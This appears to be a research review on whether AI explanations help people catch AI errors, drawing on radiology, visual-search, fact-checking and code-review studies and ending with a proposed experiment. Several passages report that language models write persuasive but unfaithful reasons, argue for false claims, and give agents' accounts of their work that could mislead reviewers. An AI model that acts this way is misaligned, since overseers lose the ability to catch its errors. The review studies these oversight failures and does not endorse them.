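Participants each judged 80 images. For each image, the AI named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and it was wrong 30% of the time. Participants answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present, so their accuracy on the AI's errors is close to a correct rejection rate. They saw 20 images with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

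When the AI was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with the written explanation than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both together. Across all the images, the differences between the four conditions cancelled out. As in several of the vehicle experiments, overall performance was a poor measure of how well people caught errors.

On average, participants nevertheless ranked the text first of the four and the heatmap last. They thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

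Kayser and colleagues recorded decision times rather than workload ratings. Participants took 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with the heatmap, 42.8 with the text and 43.1 with both. With the text, they spent longer and were still more easily persuaded, much like the people who read the biographies with highlighted words. Faster decisions therefore don't explain why they accepted errors.

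Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray and still support the wrong conclusion. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation had been rated relatively high, participants were about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

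Explanations helped when they gave good reasons for correct findings and poor reasons for wrong ones. In those cases, participants who saw both text and a heatmap were right an estimated 83.6% of the time, compared with about 77% for those who saw text alone or no explanation. This benefit remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but some of the other differences did not.

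An operator can therefore recognize wrong advice by its weak explanation. If developers trained a model to write equally convincing reasons for all its advice, the operator would lose this clue and have to find the error by examining the X-ray.

### Other studies of clinicians

Experts often know what a tool leaves out. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested this with 23 health professionals and a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Two of the ten invented patients needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, but the tool recommended sending them home because its recommendations are based only on how severe the COVID-19 is.

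For five patients, participants saw only the tool's score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw which features had contributed to the score and how the score compared with those of earlier patients. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias, but that some participants relied on the tool more or found it took more effort. Each condition included only one wrong recommendation, and it was for a different patient in each, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether explanations helped participants catch errors.

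More recent work has not settled whether explanations help experts catch AI errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

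*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) used interviews to compare explanations from an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One kind helped users verify individual lesions but did not let them check how the AI had reached its overall assessment. Users most trusted the most detailed kind, which followed clinical reasoning, but it also increased their cognitive load. An explanation may therefore make it easy to check part of a decision without helping users check the whole, while one that covers the whole decision takes more effort to use. These findings are based on users' impressions rather than counts of the errors they caught.

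*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) measured checking directly. It tracked eye movements to see whether people examining X-rays for fluid around the lungs returned to the evidence in the image. Six of the 24 AI recommendations were wrong. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of an AI error from the effect of a difficult image.

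### Why people miss rare targets

In all of these medical experiments, the AI was wrong often enough for participants to expect errors. The best evidence about rare errors comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

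Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half of all the cases showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

The low-prevalence effect gives us reason to expect operators to miss more errors when an AI seldom fails, but we cannot infer from it how many more they would miss or whether explanations would reduce the number. Checking an AI's recommendation differs from searching for a hidden tool or a tumour because the operator may have reasons to doubt the recommendation before looking at anything else. An explanation might also shorten the search by showing where the error is.

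An AI error may also be rare for two reasons at once: the condition is rare, and the AI seldom misses it. Suppose that one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer and that an AI misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist checking the AI would then meet a missed cancer only once in a thousand mammograms. If the AI also flags some healthy patients, the radiologist will probably see these false alarms far more often. Dismissing them does little to train the radiologist to find cancers that the AI has not flagged.

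### The same operator with fewer errors to catch

Results at a 25% error rate may not carry over to a 1% rate, as the table illustrates for 1,000 outputs. It uses rates from the vehicle experiment, where people with the fuller screen accepted 91% of right recommendations and rejected 73% of wrong ones. The last column assumes that the operator is just as good at telling right from wrong but more inclined to accept, and rejects only 1% of right outputs.

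| | 25% of outputs wrong | 1% wrong, same rates | 1% wrong, operator more inclined to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct rejection rate | 73% | 73% | 35% |
| Errors caught | about 183 | about 7 | 3 to 4 |
| Errors missed | about 68 | about 3 | 6 to 7 |
| Right outputs rejected | about 68 | about 89 | about 10 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 73% | 8% | 26% |

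If nothing about the operator changes, the better system is much safer, because only about three errors get through instead of 68. But more than nine in ten of the operator's rejections are now mistakes, and an operator who learns this will probably reject less often.

The last column shows the downside of that adjustment. In signal detection terms, sensitivity stays at about 1.95, the value these average rates give, and only the response bias changes, but the correct rejection rate still falls by half. The operator may not be complacent, because the change adds about four missed errors but prevents 79 needless rejections. That is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about 21 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which it might well do in medicine or aviation.

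The same calculation gives some reason to think explanations might help. People caught almost the same share of errors with the sparser screen as with the fuller one. But if the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the operator rejects only 1% of right outputs with either screen, the theory predicts a correct rejection rate of about 24% with the sparser screen and 35% with the fuller one.

An explanation that did not help people catch errors when errors were common might therefore help when they are rare, because operators could use the extra sensitivity differently. This assumes that the theory's two bell curves are equal and that people would read the explanations as carefully as they did in the experiment. Gegoff and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the second assumption, because transparency helped their participants reject wrong advice only when the automation was less reliable.

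### How far the experiments are from an ordinary shift

The next table shows how often the AI was wrong in some of the explanation experiments, and how many decisions each person made.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Decisions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy routes | 33% | 18 |
| Chest X-rays with written explanations | 30% | 80 |
| Choice between two vehicles | 25% | 200 |
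| Chest X-rays with boxes or comparison images | 25% | 8 |
| Chest X-rays with eye tracking | 25% | 24 |
| Chest X-rays with lung lesions | 10% | 50 |
| Siemens circuit boards | 2.5% | 200 |

None of these experiments combined a realistic error rate with a full working shift. The Siemens experiment came closest to a realistic rate, and workers with heatmaps rejected nearly all of the AI's few errors. Rare errors are therefore not always hard to catch, at least when people must inspect every item and can compare it with a faultless one. But the session lasted no more than 35 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought a person could watch for rare events effectively.

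Other researchers have used settings much more realistic than a web page, but have not made errors rare. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians worked in a simulated intensive care unit, where an experimenter played the bedside nurse. They examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed treatment for sepsis, with AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. Each physician saw only six patients, too few for unsafe recommendations to be rare.

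Frequent errors also keep people wary. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) cites research in which trust in an automated system fell quickly after an error and was difficult to restore fully. Someone who sees a wrong recommendation every few minutes has no time to regain that trust, while an operator whose system last failed months ago may have regained all of it. We therefore expect the experiments to overstate how closely experienced operators check a reliable system, but nobody has measured by how much.

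The main obstacle to such an experiment is time. Each participant in the vehicle experiment judged 50 wrong recommendations. At an error rate of 1%, a participant would have needed 5,000 missions to meet as many, which would take up to 35 hours at 25 seconds per mission.

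## Reviewing the work of language models and AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, operators judged one recommendation at a time, and the displays in the vehicle tasks accurately reported the system's reasoning. A language model writes its own explanation, which may not match how it produced the answer.

AI agents are also changing the supervisor's job. An agent can plan and carry out a multi-step task, such as writing and testing a program, and the supervisor may see only the finished work. The supervisor then has to decide which parts to examine, as well as whether each part is right.

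### Written reasons may not be the real ones

Language models usually give reasons for their answers even when not asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that these reasons support the answer but do not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it.

The researchers' preparations for their own experiment illustrate the problem. They took factual questions with two possible answers and asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. Both times it wrote a paragraph of supporting detail. Neither paragraph could describe how ChatGPT had chosen the answer, because the researchers had chosen it. Yet the paragraphs were similar to those ChatGPT wrote when given only the question.

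Operators lose one way of catching errors when an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the AI reached its answer. An operator could tell from the vehicle display what the Recommender had overlooked, but a language model that ignored a condition can still write that it took the condition into account. A reader can check whether the facts in the explanation are true and consistent, but even a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the process behind the answer was sound. The proposal to show busy submariners one step of an AI's written reasoning has this weakness.

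As Fok and Weld argued, faithfulness matters less when an explanation lets a reader verify a single answer. Unfaithful explanations are probably a bigger problem when an agent delivers finished work. Reviewers may use the agent's account of what it did to decide which parts to check, and an inaccurate account could lead them to check the wrong ones.

### Convincing explanations of false claims

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared written explanations with the evidence they were based on. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers.

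There were five groups of 16 people. The first had no help, and the second got ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The third got ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The fourth got two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth got both the paragraphs and the explanation.

ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly when the verdict was right and when it was wrong. Only the groups given the explanation saw the verdict.

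| | No help | Wikipedia paragraphs | Explanation | Arguments for both sides | Paragraphs and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people with the explanation judged 74% correctly and took about one minute per claim, while people with the paragraphs judged 73% correctly and took two and a half minutes. The explanation saved time without reducing overall accuracy, but people who read it rejected only 35% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and judged those claims less accurately than people who had no help.

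They also spent about as long on claims with a wrong explanation as on claims with a right one, though they had little to check the explanations against. The people who also had the paragraphs could check the explanations, and took 2.7 minutes per claim, but still rejected only 43% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. The groups are too small to show that adding the explanation made the paragraphs less useful, but there was no sign that it helped people catch errors.

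Based on these figures, people would be more accurate overall with explanations than with paragraphs if ChatGPT were right on more than about 70% of claims. They would also miss more of its errors.

Showing people arguments for and against each claim stopped them from following ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Many chose whichever argument seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, it supported the claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for games won by presenting that ranking as fact, though he was fifth.

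People who rejected wrong verdicts often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. This made up about 41% of the reasons given by people who had only the explanation. The experiment used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. A later model that contradicted itself less often would make fewer of these mistakes, but the rest would be harder to spot.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of links to web sources. In their main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model, Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

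The values of d′ and c in the table come from the average rates.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Time when the answer was wrong | 0.9 min | 1.1 min | 1.4 min | 1.4 min |

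Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong alone, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The low rejection rates are therefore weak evidence of how people handle easier questions, and the comparisons between the columns are more useful.

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The main change was in response bias, their overall tendency to accept answers. Sources helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, with little change in bias. People rejected fewer wrong answers with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone. Even with sources alone, they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

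One reason is that most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click on them. Those who clicked may already have been more doubtful or more careful, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

When participants opened a source, they also spent about a minute longer on the question. Everyone received $3.75 regardless of how many answers they got right, so if people weigh the effort of checking against its expected benefit, many had little reason to click.

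Kim and colleagues also found that weak explanations can help people avoid AI errors, much as Kayser's doctors did better when the AI gave poor reasons for wrong findings. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 30% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 17% if it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, some of that difference may be due to the questions rather than the contradictions.

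Neither experiment asked people to rate their workload, but Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, did ask about mental effort. Their 136 participants judged an AI's answers to questions about a text, and reported that explanations of right answers took less effort than explanations of wrong ones. Difficulty following an explanation may therefore be a useful warning that the answer is wrong, and making every explanation easier to read could weaken that warning.

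People who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to perform worse. This is partly because the study was designed so that the AI was wrong half the time, which made distrust a good strategy. Performance did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation.

### Quotations without a verdict

Companies that build language models pay people to rate the models' answers, and use the ratings to train and evaluate the models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who get AI help might always defer to the AI if a persuasive explanation gives them the answer.

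Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help at the same company. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. They could show raters any combination of these parts.

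The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. But the fact-checker was less accurate when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore planned to use the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and ask people about the rest.

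They then tried ten arrangements, each on a different group of about 72 raters. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results and quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help improved it significantly.

When the fact-checker's verdict on a sentence was right, raters who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, but this difference was not significant. Seeing the full output, with reasoning and verdict, raised raters' accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

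The quotations came word for word from web pages, as raters were told in the interface, so raters could trust the wording and decide for themselves what it implied. The evidence may also have been good even when the AI was wrong, because the fact-checker could find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion. The experiment therefore does not show that quotations are harmless when the AI has picked misleading ones.

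Another group of raters saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. This avoided overreliance, as in Si and colleagues' experiment, but it did not help raters when the fact-checker was right.

The benefit of the quotations did not last. When raters from the same pool repeated the task after more practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Raters did worse with the full output, including the verdict and confidence, than with no help, so a tool that helps beginners may hinder them a few months later.

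Another advantage of sending people the difficult cases is that they encounter errors more often. The fact-checker was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but about 40% of those it passed to people. Combining its confident verdicts with the majority verdicts of raters who had quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, better than the fact-checker alone.

The drawback is that nobody checks the fact-checker's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that it made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no rater would see. Those 125 make up roughly three quarters of the errors left in the combined system, and better explanations could not have helped raters catch any of them.

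### Finished code that looks right

Rating a sentence takes a few minutes at most and the question is clear, whereas someone reviewing a program has to work out what might be wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied program review with 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level.

Each participant used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. Its code for another had a visible failure, which a set of automatic checks detected and a comment explained. Its code for the third had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but did not make the checks fail. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first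 round, they learned how their three solutions had turned out.

One task was to add up gym members' charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. The table shows their progress on these defects in each round.

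| Tasks with a silent defect in which participants... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking beyond the required checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| examined a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without such a targeted check.

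Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness does not explain the result well. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed it. Many ran an existing example again or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five other tasks they produced such evidence but did not realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

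In the second round, participants chose better checks and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. The first round's results had shown them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks may also have helped. In ordinary work, a programmer might not learn about a silent defect for months, or at all.

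Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying failures. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eleven of 12 people missed the hardest defect, in code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, yet their average confidence was 4.08. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, thoroughness ratings averaged almost a point higher for the one they fixed.

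They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing and retesting the code, so the gap does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other defects.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

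Catching a visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the effect of a failure fades after a single success, but they treat the result as preliminary because only six people had a correct task in between.

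Another reason for caution is that participants fixed 9% of the silent defects that came after the correct task, compared with about 39% of those that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had simply returned to normal, the two rates should have been similar. Either a success straight after a failure is unusually reassuring, or chance played a large part.

Participants in the experiment filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, after every task, but the scores are not in the published paper, so we can't tell whether the tasks felt easier when people missed the defect. Heart rate and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. The experimenters also did not vary the agent's explanations, so the results cannot show whether a better explanation, or none, would have changed what people caught.

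### What tests and quotations can establish

The programmers' mistakes show that evidence can be checkable but incomplete. A failed test means that the code or the test is wrong, but a passed test shows only that the code works for that input. One participant saw the tests pass and assumed that the solution was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, which the task required the code to handle, and wrote a test that exposed the defect.

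Most of the reviewer's work is therefore choosing the right test. Some participants asked the agent to choose it. This can help, but if the agent's code handles refunds incorrectly, its test may contain the same mistake, and the code will pass. The reviewer still has to know which requirement the test covers. Ghosh and colleagues asked people questions about execution plans that made them name an assumption behind a step. Similar questions might direct reviewers' attention to requirements that no test has covered.

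Similarly, a reader can confirm that a quoted passage exists and says what the AI claims, but can't tell from the quotation whether the AI has found every relevant passage. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the other claims. Linking to a whole page leaves out less, but the page takes longer to read, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link.

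Even so, these forms of evidence have an advantage over written reasons. Better prose can make a wrong answer sound more plausible, but it cannot make failing code pass a test or change the words on somebody else's web page. The experiments broadly support this. In Si's and Kim's experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, while sources reduced the number they accepted and quotations left it unchanged. The main exception is that people sometimes treat the presence of evidence as a sign of quality. Several of Kim's participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it came with sources.

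Checkable evidence may also make reviewing less tiring. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers who saw tests generated by an AI assistant reported a significantly lower workload when they evaluated its code. The tests gave them something concrete to reason about, but the assistant also left them fewer suggestions to evaluate, which may explain part of the reduction. The workload score also included the programmers' confidence in their result, but their ratings of mental demand and effort fell too.

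### Where the saved effort goes

AI agents save programmers a lot of typing, and some programmers put the saved effort into checking the code. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI help finished the earlier stages of a task faster and had more time left to verify and debug the code. Of the 16 who had the AI write the code, 11 reviewed it by hand to judge its quality and make sure it followed the approach they had in mind.

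This is some of the clearest support for the view that easier work frees attention for checking. But five of the 16 did not use the time to check, and Dissanayake and colleagues' study shows that a person can inspect code and still miss the defect.

Over longer periods, people may save effort without reviewing more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time and found that their work had shifted from creating code towards verifying it. Developers seem to have spent less effort writing code but no more effort checking it, even though they now had more code that they had not written themselves.

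How much people check also seems to depend on how much they trust the AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. According to Lee and colleagues, the remaining critical thinking shifted towards verifying the AI's work and taking responsibility for it.

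The survey relied on people's own accounts, and people may not notice when they have stopped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. Some said they deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake. Others noticed they had stopped checking only after something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. The survey also cannot show whether confidence reduces thinking or whether people come to trust the AI on tasks that need less thought.

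*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload, whether the programs were short or long and at every level of experience. The programmers still had to understand the code, but they also had to manage the AI and compare its output with their own understanding. Familiarity with the programming language made them more efficient without the AI but did not reduce the extra workload from using it.

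Being responsible for an AI's output adds to people's workload. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), people described working harder because they had to verify and justify code that an AI had written. One interviewee checked the results line by line because they were accountable for them. This person's higher workload was a sign of careful supervision, and a designer who tried to reduce it might also reduce the checking.

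But nobody can check line by line indefinitely. A programmer who reviews an agent's work all day may start carefully but, by the afternoon, have little energy left to think of the test that would reveal a silent defect. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden of verifying the output of AI coding assistants and linked it to stress and fatigue. It also examined the effects of the interface, which designers can change more easily than the amount of code.

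## How to test whether saved effort leads to more caught errors

None of the experiments above shows whether operators put the effort saved by an explanation into checking the AI. To find out, researchers would have to record operators' checks, vary their other work independently of the explanation, and include AI errors about as rare as those of a good system. They could use the vehicle task, in which people accept or reject an AI's choice between two uninhabited vehicles.

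### Three displays, two workloads and two error rates

Every participant would see a map, the recommended vehicle and a folder of weather reports. The researchers would assign each participant at random to one of three displays.

The plain display would show only the recommendation. The reasons-only display would add a short paragraph, such as "Plan A arrives sooner and uses less fuel, even allowing for the rain", which would be worded just as confidently when the recommendation was wrong. The checkable display would list the delay the AI allowed for each stretch of bad weather beside the original weather report. If the AI allowed two minutes for rain and the report showed six, the operator could find the error without searching the folder. The paragraph and the list should take about equally long to read, so that reading time alone cannot explain a difference between the two displays.

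On every display, the text of a weather report would stay covered until the participant pointed at it. The researchers could then see which reports each person had read, and whether these included the one that exposed the error.

A test would need to measure more than how active people are, because careful reading can look like inactivity. When Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers reviewing an AI agent's code, those who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Eye movements were a poor substitute for measuring activity. Across all the tasks with a hidden defect, people's gaze came to rest fewer times a minute when they fixed the defect, but among people who fixed one defect and missed another, it came to rest more often when they fixed the defect.

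A study should test every display with the same wrong recommendations, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A display tested with easier errors would seem to help even if it had no effect.

To vary the load, the researchers would have participants answer messages about other vehicles. Half would get one message a minute and the other half one every ten seconds. The AI would be wrong 25% of the time for one group and 1% of the time for a separate group, because someone who had just seen many errors would probably stay wary. Participants wouldn't learn whether any recommendation had been right until the end, since real operators seldom find out immediately.

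Participants would rate their workload after every decision. The researchers would also record decision times, the share of right recommendations that participants accepted (the hit rate) and the share of wrong ones they rejected (the correct rejection rate).

### What each view predicts

The table shows what supporters of the four views should expect. The first two columns compare each explanation with the plain display.

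| | Reasons only | Checkable display | Lighter second task | Errors at 1% instead of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations free attention for checking | Lower workload, more checks, more errors caught | The same, with a larger gain | More checks, more errors caught | The gains remain |
| Easier work leads to less checking | Fewer checks, fewer errors caught | Fewer checks, little or no gain in errors caught | Depends on the theory | Checks fall further |
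| The effort of each check matters most | Little change | More errors caught, even if workload rises | Little change | Fewer checks, but people still make the easiest ones |
| One operator should not be the main safeguard | Too few errors caught | More errors caught, but still too few | A small gain at most | Too few errors caught with any display |

The reasons-only display would test a disagreement between critics of easy work and people who emphasise the effort of each check. Neither group expects the display to help people catch errors, but only the critics expect people to catch fewer errors with it than with no explanation.

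Critics would predict different results from the lighter second task. If operators neglect a system because other tasks demand their attention, they should check it more when those tasks are lighter. But if their attention shrinks when work is easy, the lighter task should not lead them to check more.

The checkable display might help people catch more errors because it saves effort that they can spend on checking, or because it puts the evidence in front of them. To separate these explanations, the experiment could include an extra group that uses the checkable display but receives enough additional messages to raise its workload ratings to match those of the plain-display group. If the extra group still caught more errors than the plain-display group, saved effort could not be the main reason.

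Researchers who favour cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, would want another group that has to open a weather report before answering. Simply making people wait may do little to help them catch rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones after a forced delay.

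To test the fourth view, researchers should set a standard in advance, such as catching 90% of wrong recommendations when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Otherwise, supporters could call any improvement a success while critics call the same result too low. The researchers should also try the same recommendations on an alternative safeguard, such as an automatic test or two people working independently, because an operator who falls short of the standard may still be better than the alternatives.

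### Why measuring workload is not enough

Researchers who only measured workload might turn to mediation analysis. This method splits the effect of an explanation into a part that passes through workload and a part that does not. In the simplest version, the part that passes through workload is

a × b.

Here a is the explanation's effect on workload, and b is the difference in the correct rejection rate associated with each extra point of workload among people with the same display.

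The estimate of a is trustworthy because random assignment should leave the groups differing only in their displays. But nobody assigned people their workload, so anything else that affects both workload and error-catching will distort the estimate of b.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Half of the operators are skilled, rate their workload at 3, and reject 80% of wrong recommendations. The other half rate it at 5 and reject 60%. An explanation then lowers everyone's workload by half a point but doesn't help anyone catch more errors.

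Among people with the same display, each extra point of workload goes with a correct rejection rate that is 10 percentage points lower, so b is −10. Multiplying this by the half-point fall in workload (−0.5 × −10) gives an estimated gain of 5 percentage points from the explanation reducing workload. Because the overall rate hasn't changed, the analysis also gives an estimated loss of 5 points by some other route. Neither effect exists, and both estimates arise only because skilled operators find the work easier and also catch more errors.

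The distortion can also go the other way. In the vehicle experiment, people reported a higher workload and rejected more wrong advice when the AI was only "somewhat confident". The lower confidence rating probably prompted them to look more carefully, which raised both their workload and the number of errors they caught. An analyst who ignored the confidence ratings might instead conclude that harder work makes people better at catching errors.

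Researchers can adjust for recorded skill or confidence ratings, but they can't record everything that matters. Varying the second task at random avoids much of this problem. Suppose the lighter task lowers workload by two points and raises the correct rejection rate by four percentage points. An explanation that lowers workload by 0.3 points, roughly the reduction in the vehicle experiment, should then raise the rate by about 0.6 percentage points through saved effort. If it raises the rate by ten percentage points, most of the gain must have another cause.

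This calculation assumes that handling fewer messages has the same effect as no longer having to work out the AI's reasons. The effects may differ because messages also occupy people's eyes and hands. The extra group with the checkable display and more messages is useful partly because it does not depend on that calculation, although it still relies on workload ratings to match the groups.

### How many errors people would have to judge

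AIs in laboratory studies are often wrong because researchers need enough data for their statistical tests. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* explains that an AI that was right 75% of the time provided enough data and was still reliable enough for people to depend on.

Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise in the correct rejection rate from 60% (p₁) to 70% (p₂). They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of wrong recommendations that people must judge in each condition is

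n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80%. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

To include 353 wrong recommendations, each condition needs about 1,400 cases if the AI is wrong 25% of the time and 35,300 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

The formula treats every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same person tend to be alike, since a careful person will catch many errors and a careless one few. If each person judges m wrong recommendations, researchers multiply n by

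1 + (m − 1)ρ.

ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's judgements are. At zero, they are no more alike than judgements by different people, and no correction is needed. At one, each person either catches every error or misses every error, so 25 judgements by one person provide no more information than a single judgement.

The table works through both error rates with an assumed ρ of 0.1 and 25 seconds per case.

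| | 25% of recommendations wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 100 | 500 |
| Time per person | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Wrong recommendations per person (m) | 25 | 5 |
| Correction, 1 + (m − 1)ρ | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Judgements of wrong recommendations per condition | about 1,200 | about 494 |
| People per condition | 48 | 99 |
| Total cases per condition | 4,800 | 49,500 |

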